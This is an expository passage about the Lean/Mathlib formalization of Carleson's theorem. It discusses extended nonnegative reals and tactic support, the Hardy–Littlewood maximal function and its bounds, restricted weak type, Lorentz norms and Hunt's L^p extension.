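These side proofs are a reason to keep all numbers in one type. The project first tried ℝ, since all the measures, integrals and suprema it needed were expected to be finite. Rothgang recalled in a December 2025 talk that this made the problem worse. A set of real numbers has a supremum only if it is nonempty and bounded above, so each use of a supremum required a proof of boundedness. Every set in [0, ∞] has a supremum, so the project gradually moved most of its quantities there, even those that are provably finite.

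Some exceptions remain, including the exponents, which the interpolation proof converts to real numbers, and the constants C₀ and C₁, which have type ℝ≥0 and are therefore finite.

The heights s in the interpolation proof now range over [0, ∞]. Mathlib previously had no measure for integrating over ℝ≥0 or [0, ∞], so the project added one for each. It also proved that three ways of writing such an integral give the same value, so the proof no longer has to convert s.

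### Tactics and infinity

The main disadvantage of [0, ∞] is that Lean's tactics are much weaker there. On ℝ, the tactic linarith proves inequalities by combining multiples of known ones, and field_simp clears denominators. Neither works on [0, ∞], where the usual rules of cancellation fail. For example, x + ∞ = y + ∞ does not imply x = y. Mathlib sets 1/0 = ∞ and 0 · ∞ = 0, so x · (1/x) = 1 fails for x = 0 and x = ∞.

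The tactic ring, which proves algebraic identities, fails to prove some true ones on [0, ∞]. For example, it can prove 3/x = 3 · x^(−1) on ℝ≥0 but not on [0, ∞]. Neither ring nor norm_num, a tactic for numerical calculations, can prove that (3/5) · (5/3) = 1 on [0, ∞]. On both types, ring also fails to prove that x − x = 0.

Goldstein (2026), in *Should I be able to use `grind` for this?*, gives an example of how much allowing the value ∞ can lengthen a proof. The example is to prove that c = 1 if c ≤ 1 and c ≥ 1/2 + c²/2. For real numbers, the second inequality is equivalent to (c − 1)² ≤ 0, so it implies c = 1 even without the first, and a single tactic finishes the proof. On [0, ∞], c = ∞ also satisfies the second inequality, and only the first rules it out. Goldstein's 14-line proof shows that c and c² are finite, converts both assumptions to real numbers, solves the problem there and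 converts the result back. David Ledvinka replied with an eight-line version, which treats c = ∞ separately and otherwise works in ℝ≥0.

Ledvinka's proof relied on a recent improvement to linarith, which for a long time did not work on ℝ≥0 either. In *linarith over NNReal*, Li (2025) attributes this to subtraction, which never goes below 0 on ℝ≥0 or [0, ∞]. For example, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2, so one cannot freely move terms across an inequality. The usual remedy was to translate every assumption to ℝ by hand. By 26 February 2026, Mathlib had a version of linarith that works on ℝ≥0.

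Ledvinka also planned to automate the conversion from [0, ∞] to finite numbers, and in August 2026 Mathlib gained a tactic for this. It splits the problem into cases according to whether each variable is finite or infinite. If all variables are finite, the problem becomes one about real numbers. If one of them is ∞, the problem is usually simple, since ∞ plus anything is ∞. The tactic came a year after the main Carleson formalization was complete, so contributors to the formalization had to do without it.

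The Carleson contributors had a tactic called finiteness, which proves that an expression is not ∞. It came from the earlier formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and they extended it to cover the cases they needed. For instance, to prove that 1/(x + y + 1) is finite, finiteness calls another tactic, positivity, to show that the denominator is not 0. The number 1/x is non-zero exactly when x is finite, but positivity does not yet call finiteness to check that x is finite.

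### Functions instead of equivalence classes

Textbooks usually treat two functions that agree almost everywhere as the same element of L^p, so the elements are equivalence classes of functions. For p ≥ 1, this makes the L^p norm a true norm, since any function with norm 0 belongs to the class of the zero function. Mathlib contains this space as `Lp`. The Carleson project instead works mostly with individual functions and the condition `MemLp`, as in the statement of the interpolation theorem.

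Becker and colleagues note that the mathematical difference between functions and equivalence classes is very small, because nearly every operation in the project gives the same result, up to a set of measure zero, for functions that agree almost everywhere. In Lean, however, equivalence classes are much more cumbersome. For functions, (f + g)(x) = f(x) + g(x) holds at every x by definition, whereas for classes one must first choose a representative of each of f, g and f + g, and the equation then holds only for almost every x.

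For a single sum, this costs a few extra lines. It gets worse when sums appear inside other expressions, as in

∫∫ (f + g)(xy) dx dy = ∫∫ ( f(xy) + g(xy) ) dx dy.

If f and g are functions on the line, both sides are the same by definition. If they are classes, a proof in Lean has to include all of the following easy argument. Let N be the set of measure zero where the equation for the representatives fails. We have to show that, for almost every x, xy lies outside N for almost every y. If x is not 0, the values of y for which xy lies in N form the set N scaled by 1/x, which also has measure zero. If x = 0, then xy = 0 for every y, and 0 might belong to N, but this affects only one value of x.

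Extended norms are another reason to prefer functions to elements of Lp. The space Lp requires values in a normed space, because its elements must form a normed space. MemLp has no such requirement, so lemmas about it could be generalized to functions into [0, ∞].

Working with individual functions means that MemLp has to require measurability separately. In February 2026, van Doorn proposed in *eLpNorm junk value* to simplify this by setting the L^p norm of every non-measurable function to ∞. A finite norm would then imply measurability, so MemLp could require only that the norm is finite. The triangle inequality, where it holds, would no longer need a measurability assumption. But some other facts would start to need one, such as the fact that a function with smaller absolute values has a smaller norm.

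### Was the change worth its cost?

The change was larger than planned. Van Doorn proposed to start by generalizing only the definitions, and expected few consequences for the rest of Mathlib. But the interpolation proof uses many lemmas about L^p norms, and each had to be proved for functions into [0, ∞] before the theorem could be.

In October 2024, van Doorn had considered proving directly that the maximal function is finite almost everywhere, without changing Mathlib's definitions. Together with the bounds on the converted function, this would have given the same information. For Carleson's theorem alone, it would probably have been less work. But every later operator with values in [0, ∞] would have needed two statements, one about the converted function and one about where the original is infinite, whereas the general theorem needs only one.

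Allowing infinite values also makes a little more work for users of Mathlib. One change in *Using enorm more in mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) generalizes part of a file on integrable functions, adding 139 lines and removing 98. Most of the change consists of finiteness conditions that used to be automatic, because an ordinary norm is never ∞. Lean's `finiteness` tactic can often prove these conditions, but not always.

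The extended norm, which takes values in [0, ∞], also simplified some proofs about ordinary normed spaces. Mathlib has two versions of the ordinary norm, one with values in ℝ and one with values in ℝ≥0, and many proofs had to convert between them. The extended norm often makes this unnecessary, since measures and integrals of non-negative functions already take values in [0, ∞]. Yaël Dillies, who rewrote many of Mathlib's statements to use the extended norm, began to think that it "was the right object all along".

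The generalization continued after the main Carleson formalization was complete. Felix Pernegger introduced a weaker notion of extended metric space that includes [0, ∞] with its usual topology. Pernegger then extended Mathlib's definition of total variation, which measures the total amount a function rises and falls, to functions with values in [0, ∞].

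## The Hardy–Littlewood maximal function

The running average on (0, ∞) has only one interval to work with at each point x, the one from 0 to x. The Hardy–Littlewood maximal function considers every ball centred at x and takes the largest average:

Mf(x) = sup_(r>0) (1/μ(B(x, r))) ∫_(B(x,r)) |f| dμ.

Here B(x, r) is the set of points at distance less than r from x, and "sup" stands for the least upper bound. On the line, B(x, r) is the interval from x − r to x + r. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood studied the maximal function in 1930. A bound on Mf also bounds the averages of f over balls of every radius.

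### An interval on the line

Let f equal 1 on [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere. If 0 < x < 1, a short enough interval around x lies inside [0, 1], so the average of f over it is 1. No average of f exceeds 1, so Mf(x) = 1.

Now let x > 1. The interval from x − r to x + r reaches into [0, 1] only when r > x − 1. For r between x − 1 and x, it covers a length r − (x − 1) of [0, 1], and the average is

(r − (x − 1))/(2r) = 1/2 − (x − 1)/(2r),

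which increases with r. From r = x onwards the interval covers all of [0, 1], and the average 1/(2r) decreases. The best radius is therefore r = x, which gives Mf(x) = 1/(2x). By symmetry, Mf(x) = 1/(2(1 − x)) for x < 0. At the points 0 and 1 themselves, Mf is 1/2.

The integral of 1/(2x) from 1 to ∞ diverges, so Mf is not in L^1 even though f has L^1 norm 1. Hence M does not have strong type (1, 1). For any function f on the line, Mf is integrable only if f is 0 almost everywhere. If the integral of |f| from −R to R is m > 0, then for |x| > R the interval of radius 2|x| around x contains [−R, R], so Mf(x) ≥ m/(4|x|), and the integral of this bound over |x| > R diverges.

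The weak L^1 norm of Mf is 1. For s between 1/2 and 1, Mf exceeds s exactly on (0, 1), so s · d_(Mf)(s) = s. For s below 1/2, Mf exceeds s between 1 − 1/(2s) and 1/(2s), an interval of length 1/s − 1, so s · d_(Mf)(s) = 1 − s. These values never exceed 1, and they approach 1 both as s rises to 1 and as s falls to 0.

For the L^2 norm, the two tails contribute equally:

∫ (Mf)² dx = 1 + 2 ∫₁^∞ 1/(4x²) dx = 1.5.

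So the L^2 norm of Mf is √1.5, about 1.22, while that of f is 1.

### The two endpoint bounds

Like the running average, M has strong type (∞, ∞) with constant 1, because no average of |f| exceeds ‖f‖_∞.

The weak bound on L^1 takes more work. If Mf(x) > s, then some ball B centred at x satisfies

μ(B) < (1/s) ∫_B |f| dμ.

Balls of this kind cover the set where Mf > s, but we cannot simply add up the inequalities, because the balls may overlap. In the example, the best intervals for x = 2, 3, 4, … run from 0 to 2x and all contain [0, 1], so the sum would count the same unit of mass once for each interval.

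Vitali's covering argument gets around this by selecting disjoint balls. From a finite collection of balls, we choose one with the largest radius and discard every other ball that meets it. We repeat this with the remaining balls until none are left. The chosen balls B₁, …, B_k are disjoint, and every discarded ball B, of radius r, meets some chosen ball B_i of radius r_i ≥ r. Any point of B is within 2r of a point that the two balls share, and the shared point is within r_i of the centre of B_i, so every point of B is within r_i + 2r ≤ 3r_i of that centre. The balls 3B_i, with the same centres and three times the radii, therefore cover all the original balls.

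On the line, tripling the radius triples the length, so the union of the original balls has measure at most

3 · Σ μ(B_i) ≤ (3/s) · Σ ∫_(B_i) |f| dμ ≤ (3/s) · ‖f‖_1.

The last step uses the fact that the B_i are disjoint.

It remains to pass from finitely many balls to the whole set where Mf > s. Take any compact subset of it. Finitely many of the balls cover this subset, so its measure is at most 3‖f‖_1/s. The measure of the whole set is the least upper bound of the measures of its compact subsets, so the same bound holds for it. Hence M has weak type (1, 1) on the line with constant 3. The same argument in n dimensions gives 3^n. (The usual version for infinite families enlarges the balls five times, which leads to the constant 5^n in Vybiral's lecture notes.)

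The constant 3 can be improved. The example shows only that the constant must be at least 1, and Antonios Melas proved in 2003 that the best constant on the line is (11 + √61)/12, about 1.57.

The weak bound is already enough for one of the main applications of M, Lebesgue's differentiation theorem. For an integrable function f on the line, the averages of f over shrinking intervals around x tend to f(x) for almost every x. This is clear if f is continuous. In general, choose a continuous integrable function h with ‖f − h‖_1 ≤ ε. As the intervals shrink, the averages of h tend to h(x), so the averages of f eventually differ from f(x) by at most

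M(f − h)(x) + |f(x) − h(x)|,

up to an arbitrarily small error. For this sum to exceed 2s, one of its two terms must exceed s. By the weak bound, the first does so on a set of measure at most 3ε/s, and by Chebyshev's inequality the second does so on a set of measure at most ε/s. Since ε was arbitrary, the set where the averages stay more than 2s away from f(x) has measure zero.

### Doubling spaces

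The covering argument uses the geometry of the line only to compare the measure of 3B_i with that of B_i. A measure on a metric space is doubling if there is a number a such that

μ(B(x, 2r)) ≤ 2^a · μ(B(x, r)) for every point x and every r > 0.

Length on the line satisfies this inequality with a = 1, and volume in n dimensions satisfies it with a = n. The ball 3B_i lies inside 4B_i, so applying the inequality twice gives μ(3B_i) ≤ 2^(2a) · μ(B_i). The rest of the argument works unchanged on the doubling spaces of the Carleson project, which are complete and locally compact, so M has weak type (1, 1) with constant 2^(2a). On the line, this gives 4 instead of 3. The project's main theorem assumes a ≥ 4 for convenience, which makes the constant at least 256.

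The constant in the weak bound must depend on the doubling constant. Take a space with a centre o and N outer points, each at distance 1 from o and 2 from every other outer point, and give every point measure 1. The ball of radius 1 around o contains only o, and the ball of radius 2 contains the whole space, so 2^a must be at least N + 1. Let f be 1 at o and 0 elsewhere. The ball of radius 2 around an outer point contains only that point and o, so Mf is 1/2 there. Mf therefore exceeds every s < 1/2 at all N + 1 points, while ‖f‖_1 = 1, so the constant in the weak bound must be at least (N + 1)/2.

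### The strong bounds

We still have to check two hypotheses of the interpolation theorem, subadditivity and measurability. M is subadditive with A = 1 at every point because Mf is a supremum of averages of |f|. To show that Mf is measurable, we can restrict the supremum to rational radii, since if rational numbers r′ increase to r, the balls B(x, r′) increase to B(x, r) and the averages converge. Mf is then a supremum of countably many measurable functions, so it is measurable.

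With the endpoints (1, 1) and (∞, ∞), the theorem gives, for every finite p above 1,

‖Mf‖_p ≤ 2 · (C₀ · p/(p − 1))^(1/p) · ‖f‖_p,

where C₀ is the constant in the weak bound. The case p = ∞ is the other endpoint. So M has strong type (p, p) for every p above 1.

On the line, with p = 2 and C₀ = 3, the theorem guarantees a constant of 2√6, about 4.90. The ratio in the example was √1.5, exactly a quarter of this. Part of the gap comes from the covering argument. With Melas's constant instead of 3, the theorem would guarantee about 3.54.

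Part of the gap also comes from the choice of f, since other functions have a larger ratio. Let f(x) = |x|^(−1/2). For ρ ≥ 1, the average of f over the interval of radius ρ|x| around x is

f(x) · (√(ρ + 1) + √(ρ − 1))/ρ.

At ρ = 2/√3, the factor is about 1.61, so Mf ≥ 1.61 · f everywhere. This f is not in L^2, because the integral of 1/|x| diverges, though only logarithmically. If we restrict f to δ < |x| < 1, the estimate fails noticeably only near the ends of this range. As δ tends to 0, the share of the integral of f² that comes from those parts also tends to 0, so the best constant at p = 2 is at least 1.61.

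The constant has to grow as p decreases to 1. For the indicator function of [0, 1], the integral of (Mf)^p is 1 + 2^(1−p)/(p − 1). At p = 1.1, the L^p norm of Mf is therefore about 8.4, while the theorem gives an upper bound of 48.

In high dimensions the guaranteed constant is much larger than necessary. With C₀ = 3^n and p = 2, it is 2√2 · 3^(n/2), or about 690 for n = 10. Elias Stein proved that for each p above 1 a single constant works in every dimension, so the exponential growth comes from the covering argument and not from M.

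### Which bound comes first

In their abstract, Portegies and Rothgang write that their theorem "enables proving weak type estimates" for the maximal function. In the introduction, however, they assume the weak L^1 bound and use the theorem to derive the L^p bounds for 1 < p < ∞ from it and the L^∞ bound.

The theorem could not give the weak L^1 bound from any other pair of endpoints either. Its conclusion is always a strong bound, so interpolating to (1, 1) would prove that M has strong type (1, 1), which the example rules out. For p above 1, the theorem implies weak type (p, p) only because strong type implies weak type, and the abstract is accurate in that limited sense. The weak bound on L^1 needs the covering argument, which the Carleson project had to formalize separately.

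### From finitely many balls to the standard definition

The Carleson project worked from a blueprint, a very detailed proof in ordinary language written to guide a formalization. The first version, in *Carleson Operators on Doubling Metric Measure Spaces* (Becker, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024), begins with a finite collection 𝓑 of balls rather than all balls. It defines M_𝓑 f(x) as the largest average of |f| over the balls in 𝓑 that contain x, or 0 if there are none. If f is integrable on each ball in 𝓑, then M_𝓑 f is finite everywhere.

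For a collection 𝓑 of N balls, even the strong L^1 bound is easy. The integral of M_𝓑 f is at most the sum of the integrals of |f| over the N balls, which is at most N · ‖f‖_1. But this constant grows with N, so the estimate gives no bound for the collection of all balls. The covering argument gives a weak bound with constant 2^(2a), which does not depend on N.

The balls in 𝓑 must contain x but need not be centred there, while the standard definition uses balls centred at x. In the example, allowing all intervals that contain x would give 1/x instead of 1/(2x) for x > 1. On a doubling space, the two versions differ by at most a factor of 2^(2a), because a ball B of radius r that contains x lies inside B(x, 2r), which lies inside 3B, so the measure of B(x, 2r) is at most 2^(2a) · μ(B).

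The blueprint proves the strong bounds for M_𝓑 directly, by cutting f at a moving height as in the simplest case of the interpolation theorem. It gives the constant as 2^(2a) · p/(p − 1). The calculation there actually leads to 2 · (2^(2a) · p/(p − 1))^(1/p), which is nearly twice as large when p is close to 1. The stated constant is nevertheless correct. Dividing the output height unevenly, with the best division from the simplest case, gives

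2^(2a/p) · p^(1/p) · p/(p − 1),

and this never exceeds it.

The Carleson proof also uses the variant (M_𝓑(|f|^u))^(1/u), where u ≥ 1. This variant is bounded on L^p if p > u, which follows from applying the strong bound for M_𝓑 at the exponent p/u to |f|^u.

The blueprint aims to define a function Mf whose value at each point is at least the average of |f| over every ball containing that point. To cover all balls, it chooses a countable family, applies the bounds to the first n balls and lets n tend to infinity. In the 2024 version, the family had only the radii 1, 2, 4, and so on, which is not enough. If f is 1 on a very short interval and 0 elsewhere, its average over that interval is 1, but its averages over balls of radius 1 or more are tiny. The final version, in *A Blueprint for the Formalization of Carleson's Theorem* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2025), uses the radii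 2^k for all integers k, including negative ones.

That version still has a small gap. For a given ball B(x, r), the proof picks a ball of the family that contains x and then assumes that this ball contains all of B(x, r), which may be false. Doubling the radii in the family and replacing 2^(2a) with 2^(3a) in the definition of Mf repairs the argument.

The Lean proof uses the standard definition of the maximal function, with a supremum over all radii, instead of the version with finitely many balls. Becker and colleagues call that version "somewhat inelegant" in their account of the formalization. It was meant to simplify matters, but it required an extra limiting argument, and contributors had to specify various finite collections of balls, some of which were slightly wrong at first. The drawback of the standard definition is that Mf can be infinite, which led the project to introduce extended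 norms.

The formal version also covers more functions. The blueprint constructs Mf only for bounded f, but later applies M to the output of a singular integral operator, and that output need not be bounded. According to a note in the final blueprint by Becker and colleagues, the formalization proves the stronger statement needed there.

### The maximal function in Lean and Rocq

In Lean, the definition of M applies to any function f from a pseudo-metric space with a measure to any space with an extended norm, so f may take the value ∞. In a pseudo-metric space, different points can be at distance 0. For example, we can measure the distance between two points of the strip 0 < y < 1 in the plane by their horizontal distance alone. The balls are then rectangles of height 1. The covering argument still works because it uses only the triangle inequality and doubling.

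The doubling condition is a class in the code, shown here slightly shortened:

```
class IsDoubling (μ : Measure X) (A : ℝ≥0) : Prop where
  measure_ball_two_le_same :
    ∀ (x : X) r, μ (ball x (2 * r)) ≤ A * μ (ball x r)
```

The A in this class is the doubling constant 2^a, not the subadditivity constant. The code does not require r to be positive, because a ball with radius 0 or less is empty and the inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 0.

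The project proved that M has strong type (p, p) for every p above 1. Portegies and Rothgang contributed significantly to this proof, and they also credit Pietro Monticone, James Sundstrom, Jeremy Tan and Lua Viana Reis with significant contributions. They cite the result as evidence that their interpolation theorem is usable in practice, since the theorem applies to the maximal function in this generality.

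Before the Carleson project, Rocq (formerly Coq) was the only proof assistant with a formalization of the maximal function. Reynald Affeldt and Zachary Stone wrote it as part of their work on Lebesgue's differentiation theorem. Their version covers functions from ℝ to ℝ, where every ball is an interval and tripling its radius triples its length. This is enough for the differentiation theorem on the line. The proof of the generalized Carleson theorem works on an arbitrary doubling space, so the project could not have used a version restricted to the line, even if one had existed in Lean.

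## Carleson's theorem and the missing version for Lorentz spaces

Carleson's theorem is about Fourier series. For a function f on the line with period 2π, the Fourier coefficients and partial sums are

c_n = (1/2π) ∫₀^(2π) f(x) · e^(−inx) dx and S_N f(x) = Σ_(n=−N)^N c_n · e^(inx).

By about 1910, mathematicians knew that S_N f converges to f in the L^2 norm if f has finite L^2 norm over a period. But convergence in norm leaves open whether S_N f(x) tends to f(x) at any particular point x. As Becker and colleagues recount, Nikolai Luzin conjectured in 1913 that it does for almost every x. In 1923 Andrei Kolmogorov found an L^1 function whose Fourier series diverges at almost every point, which made the conjecture look doubtful. Lennart Carleson tried to construct an L^2 counterexample in the 1960s. He found that it would need contradictory properties, and so proved the conjecture in 1966.

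The Carleson project formalized the case of continuous functions:

```
theorem classical_carleson {f : ℝ → ℂ}
    (cont_f : Continuous f) (periodic_f : f.Periodic (2 * π)) :
    ∀ᵐ x, Tendsto (partialFourierSum · f x) atTop (nhds (f x))
```

Here ∀ᵐ x means "for almost every x", and the rest of the line means that S_N f(x) tends to f(x) as N tends to infinity. The theorem would be false with "every" in place of "almost every", even for continuous functions.

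### From convergence to a bound on an operator

The proof has the same outline as that of Lebesgue's differentiation theorem. Convergence is easy for a smooth function h, so we approximate f by h and bound S_N(f − h) for all N at once. The project does this with a version of the Carleson operator:

Tf(x) = sup_n sup_(r>0) | ∫_(r<|x−y|<1) f(y) · κ(x − y) · e^(iny) dy |,

where n runs over the integers and κ(t) = (1 − |t|)/(1 − e^(it)) for 0 < |t| < 1. Near 0, κ(t) behaves like i/t. The link to Fourier series is that S_N f(x) is 1/(2π) times the integral of f(y) against the following sum at t = x − y:

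Σ_(n=−N)^N e^(int) = e^(−iNt)/(1 − e^(it)) + e^(iNt)/(1 − e^(−it)).

Up to a bounded error, the two terms are κ and its complex conjugate, each multiplied by a pure oscillation. So |S_N g| is at most the sum of Tg, T applied to the conjugate of g, and a constant times the L^1 norm of g over a period.

Write 1_F for the indicator function of F, which is 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, and |F| for the length of F. The project proved that if F and G have finite length and |g| ≤ 1_F, then

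∫_G Tg dx ≤ C · |F|^(1/2) · |G|^(1/2), with C = 2^(474·4³).

This C has more than 9,000 digits, but its size does not matter here. For a continuous f and any ε > 0, there is a smooth periodic h with |f − h| ≤ ε everywhere. Let F be the interval from −1 to 2π + 1, and let G be the set of points in (0, 2π) where T(f − h) exceeds s. On F, (f − h)/ε is at most 1 in absolute value, so

s · |G| ≤ ∫_G T(f − h) dx ≤ ε · C · |F|^(1/2) · |G|^(1/2),

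and hence |G| ≤ (εC/s)² · |F|. For fixed s, the right-hand side tends to 0 with ε. The conjugate of f − h satisfies the same bound, so the partial sums converge to f almost everywhere.

### The theorem on doubling spaces

The project deduced this estimate from a much more general one, the metric space Carleson theorem. It replaces the line with a doubling space X, the kernel κ(x − y) with a function K(x, y), and the frequencies ny with a collection Θ of real-valued functions θ(y). The operator is then

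Tf(x) = sup_(θ∈Θ) sup_(0<R₁<R₂) | ∫_(R₁<ρ(x,y)<R₂) K(x, y) · f(y) · e^(iθ(y)) dμ(y) |,

where ρ is the distance on X. The size of K(x, y) may be at most a constant divided by the measure of the ball around x that reaches to y, and K must vary slowly in y. On the line, 1/(x − y) is such a kernel.

For each ball B, the collection Θ has a distance that limits how differently two of its functions can vary over B. For the frequencies ny and my on an interval of radius R, this distance is roughly R · |n − m|. If θ and ζ are far apart on B, then e^(i(θ−ζ)) must oscillate so strongly that its integral against any Lipschitz function supported on B is small. Polynomials of bounded degree that vanish at 0 also satisfy these conditions, so the theorem covers the polynomial Carleson operator that Victor Lie studied earlier.

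The theorem also assumes that a related operator T_*, which has no oscillating factor, satisfies ‖T_*g‖_2 ≤ 2^(a³) · ‖g‖_2, where a is the doubling exponent. It concludes that for 1 < q ≤ 2, for all Borel sets F and G, and for every Borel function f with |f| ≤ 1_F,

∫_G Tf dμ ≤ (2^(443a³) / (q − 1)^6) · μ(G)^(1−1/q) · μ(F)^(1/q).

So one L^2 bound without oscillation implies a bound that holds for all θ at once.

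The project opened to contributors in June 2024, and by 25 September they had formalized 92 of the 183 lemmas (van Doorn, 2024, *Milestone*). On 15 July 2025, van Doorn called the formalization "essentially finished" (van Doorn, 2025, *Finalizing Tasks*). The team later found that they could decrease one parameter without changing any proof, which reduces the 443 in the exponent to 46.

### Where the proof uses interpolation

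The proof divides X into nested "cubes" at finitely many scales. For each cube, it divides Θ into pieces so that functions in the same piece differ little over that cube. A cube together with one of its pieces is called a tile, and the operator becomes a sum of simpler operators, one for each tile. The proof sorts most tiles into antichains, in which no two tiles are comparable, and forests, which consist of trees of related tiles. It then bounds the sum over each antichain and each forest separately.

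The first bound only needs to cover the part of G outside a subset G′ with at most half the measure of G. Part of G′ consists of points around which F is unusually dense, meaning that the maximal function M1_F exceeds λ · μ(F)/μ(G) for a large λ. By the weak L^1 bound for M, with constant C₀, this part has measure at most C₀ · μ(G)/λ. To bound the integral over G′, one applies the first bound again with G′ in place of G, and repeats this for each new exceptional subset. Each step multiplies the estimate by at most 2^(−(1−1/q)), so the total is at most 4/(q − 1) times the first estimate. The final theorem therefore has (q − 1)^6 in the denominator, while the bound outside G′ has (q − 1)^5.

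The antichains need the strong bounds for M, which come from interpolation. Let δ be the largest fraction that F occupies of any ball relevant to the antichain. Since |f| ≤ 1_F, Hölder's inequality gives, for 1 ≤ u < 2 and every such ball,

average of |f| ≤ (average of |f|^u)^(1/u) · δ^(1−1/u).

The first factor on the right is at most (M(|f|^u))^(1/u), up to a constant, and the strong bound for M on L^(2/u) controls the L^2 norm of this function. The estimate therefore gains a power of δ. In the 2024 blueprint, the antichain estimate of Becker and colleagues contains the factor δ^(1/q−1/2). A larger power requires u closer to 2, which brings 2/u closer to 1, where the strong bound for M gets worse.

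For the trees, the proof compares the sum of the tile operators with T_* and maximal functions, and uses the L^2 bounds of both. The version of the theorem that implies the classical one also uses the L^2 bound for M. In that version, K varies slowly in both variables, and the L^2 assumption is on the simpler integrals T_r over the points at distance at least r from x. Cotlar's inequality bounds T_*f by maximal functions of f and T_r f, so an L^2 bound for T_r gives one for T_*.

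These steps need only the simplest case of Marcinkiewicz's theorem, which is the case the blueprint proved. By September 2024, Portegies had already proved the general theorem in Lean. Van Doorn noted that month that the blueprint did not explicitly depend on the general theorem, but that the project could use it in two places. The final code derives the bounds for M from it. Portegies and Rothgang call the theorem "a key prerequisite", which is true of the Lean proof, although the special case is enough for the proof on paper.

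The team kept results that other projects might need in a separate folder intended for Mathlib. To make these results reusable, the team tried to prove them in greater generality than Carleson's theorem required. Becker and colleagues write that this would have been easier if the blueprint had already contained the general statements and proofs.

### Restricted weak type

The main theorem bounds an integral over G, but this is a weak bound in another form. Let C be the constant and take for G the set where Tf > s. (If it has infinite measure, use subsets of finite measure.) The integral over G is at least s · μ(G), so

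s · μ(G)^(1/q) ≤ C · μ(F)^(1/q).

The weak L^q norm of Tf is therefore at most C times the L^q norm of 1_F. Conversely, if Tf has weak L^q norm K, integrating its distribution function over all heights bounds its integral over G by q/(q − 1) · K · μ(G)^(1−1/q). An operator that satisfies such a bound for all f with |f| ≤ 1_F has restricted weak type (q, q).

This condition is weaker than weak type (q, q). For example, on (0, ∞), let

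Tf(x) = x^(−1/2) · ∫₀^∞ |f(y)| · y^(−1/2) dy.

If |f| ≤ 1_F and F has length m, the integral is at most 2√m, which it attains when f is the indicator function of (0, m). So T has restricted weak type (2, 2) with constant 2. Let f(y) = y^(−1/2)/|log y| on (0, 1/2) and 0 elsewhere. The integral of f² is 1/log 2, but Tf is infinite everywhere because the integral of 1/(y · |log y|) diverges at 0. So T does not have weak type (2, 2).

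The interpolation theorem in Lean assumes weak type at both endpoints, so the bounds from the main theorem are not enough to apply it to the Carleson operator. According to the 2024 blueprint, "interpolation techniques" recover strong L^q bounds for 1 < q < 2, but these techniques start from restricted weak type.

### Lorentz norms

Restricted weak type fits naturally into a family of norms with two exponents. For finite p and r, the Lorentz norm of f is

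‖f‖_(p,r) = ( p ∫₀^∞ (s · d_f(s)^(1/p))^r ds/s )^(1/r),

and for r = ∞, a supremum over s replaces the integral and gives the weak L^p norm. For r = p, the integral becomes p ∫ s^(p−1) · d_f(s) ds, which equals ‖f‖_p^p by the identity between the L^p norm and the distribution function. (Like the weak norm, the Lorentz norm isn't always a true norm.)

Now let f equal h on a set of measure m and 0 elsewhere. Its distribution function is m for s < h and 0 from there on, so

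‖f‖_(p,r) = (p/r)^(1/r) · h · m^(1/p).

For the indicator function of a set of measure m, the exponent r changes only the constant in the Lorentz norm. The norm is m^(1/p) for r = p and r = ∞, and p · m^(1/p) for r = 1.

For a function with many different heights, r matters much more. For example, let f be 1 on a set of measure 1, 2 on a set of measure 1/4, 4 on a set of measure 1/16, and so on, for 100 disjoint sets. Each step alone has L^2 norm 1. The weak L^2 norm of f is about 1.15, its L^2 norm is 10, and ‖f‖_(2,1) is about 116. In general, UCLA's *247A Notes on Lorentz spaces* cut f into slices where |f| lies between 2^m and 2^(m+1), and prove that ‖f‖_(p,r) is comparable to the r-th root of the sum of the r-th powers of the slices' L^p norms. So, up to constants, the Lorentz norm increases as r decreases.

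The case r = 1 corresponds to restricted weak type. A non-negative function f is the integral of the indicators of the sets where f > s, over all s > 0. If T is subadditive with A = 1 and we can pass from finite sums to this integral, then the restricted bound for each indicator gives

∫_G |Tf| dν ≤ ∫₀^∞ C · ν(G)^(1−1/p) · d_f(s)^(1/p) ds = (C/p) · ν(G)^(1−1/p) · ‖f‖_(p,1).

If an operator T has restricted weak type (p, p), then the weak L^p norm of Tf is at most a constant times ‖f‖_(p,1). In *The Real Interpolation of Lorentz Spaces*, Tao makes this connection part of the definition of the norm. He writes f as a sum of terms c_k · 2^(−k/p) · f_k, where |f_k| ≤ 1 and f_k vanishes outside a set of measure 2^k. For r = 1, the norm is the smallest possible sum of the coefficients c_k.

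The Carleson project's *Carleson.ToMathlib.LorentzType* contains a Lean proof of this implication for complex-valued functions, with the constant 4C/p. The factor of 4 comes from splitting f into the positive and negative parts of its real and imaginary parts. The Lean theorem also requires the input measure to have no atoms (indivisible pieces of positive measure) and T to have a continuity property for increasing sequences of functions, which justifies passing from sums to the integral.

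### Hunt's extension to L^p

Richard Hunt extended Carleson's theorem in 1968 to L^p functions for every p above 1. The Carleson project's *Carleson.Classical.CarlesonHunt* states it in Lean for functions with any period. (A footnote in Portegies and Rothgang gives the range as p ≥ 1, but Kolmogorov's example rules out p = 1, and the Lean statement assumes p > 1.)

The earlier argument does not carry over directly. If f is in L^p, one can choose a smooth h that makes ‖f − h‖_p small, but f − h may still be unbounded. In that case, no multiple of an indicator function bounds |f − h|, so the restricted bound does not apply.

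The project's solution is to interpolate between Lorentz spaces, using another theorem of Hunt's. In the version in UCLA's notes, T is sublinear and has restricted weak types (p₀, q₀) and (p₁, q₁), with all exponents at least 1, p₀ ≠ p₁ and q₀ ≠ q₁. Then for every r from 1 to ∞ and every interpolated pair (p, q),

‖Tf‖_(q,r) ≤ constant · ‖f‖_(p,r).

If p ≤ q, taking r = q gives the strong bound. The left-hand side is then the L^q norm of Tf, and the right-hand side is at most a constant times ‖f‖_p, because the Lorentz norm for r = q is at most a constant times the one for r = p.

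The proof in the notes also cuts functions into slices. Suppose that p₀ = q₀ and p₁ = q₁, and that one slice of f is supported on a set of measure α and one slice of a test function on a set of measure β. The two endpoint bounds differ from the bound we want at the exponent p by the factors (α/β)^(1/p₀−1/p) and (α/β)^(1/p₁−1/p). One exponent is positive and the other negative, so the smaller factor decays as a power of α/β when α/β tends to 0 or to infinity. Only pairs of slices with comparable measures contribute much, and the sum over all pairs converges.

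For the Carleson operator, the main theorem gives restricted weak type (q, q) for every q with 1 < q ≤ 2. Each q with 1 < q < 2 lies between two such exponents, so Hunt's theorem gives a strong type (q, q) bound. On a bounded interval, every function in L^p with p ≥ 2 also lies in L^q for these q, so the result covers all p > 1.

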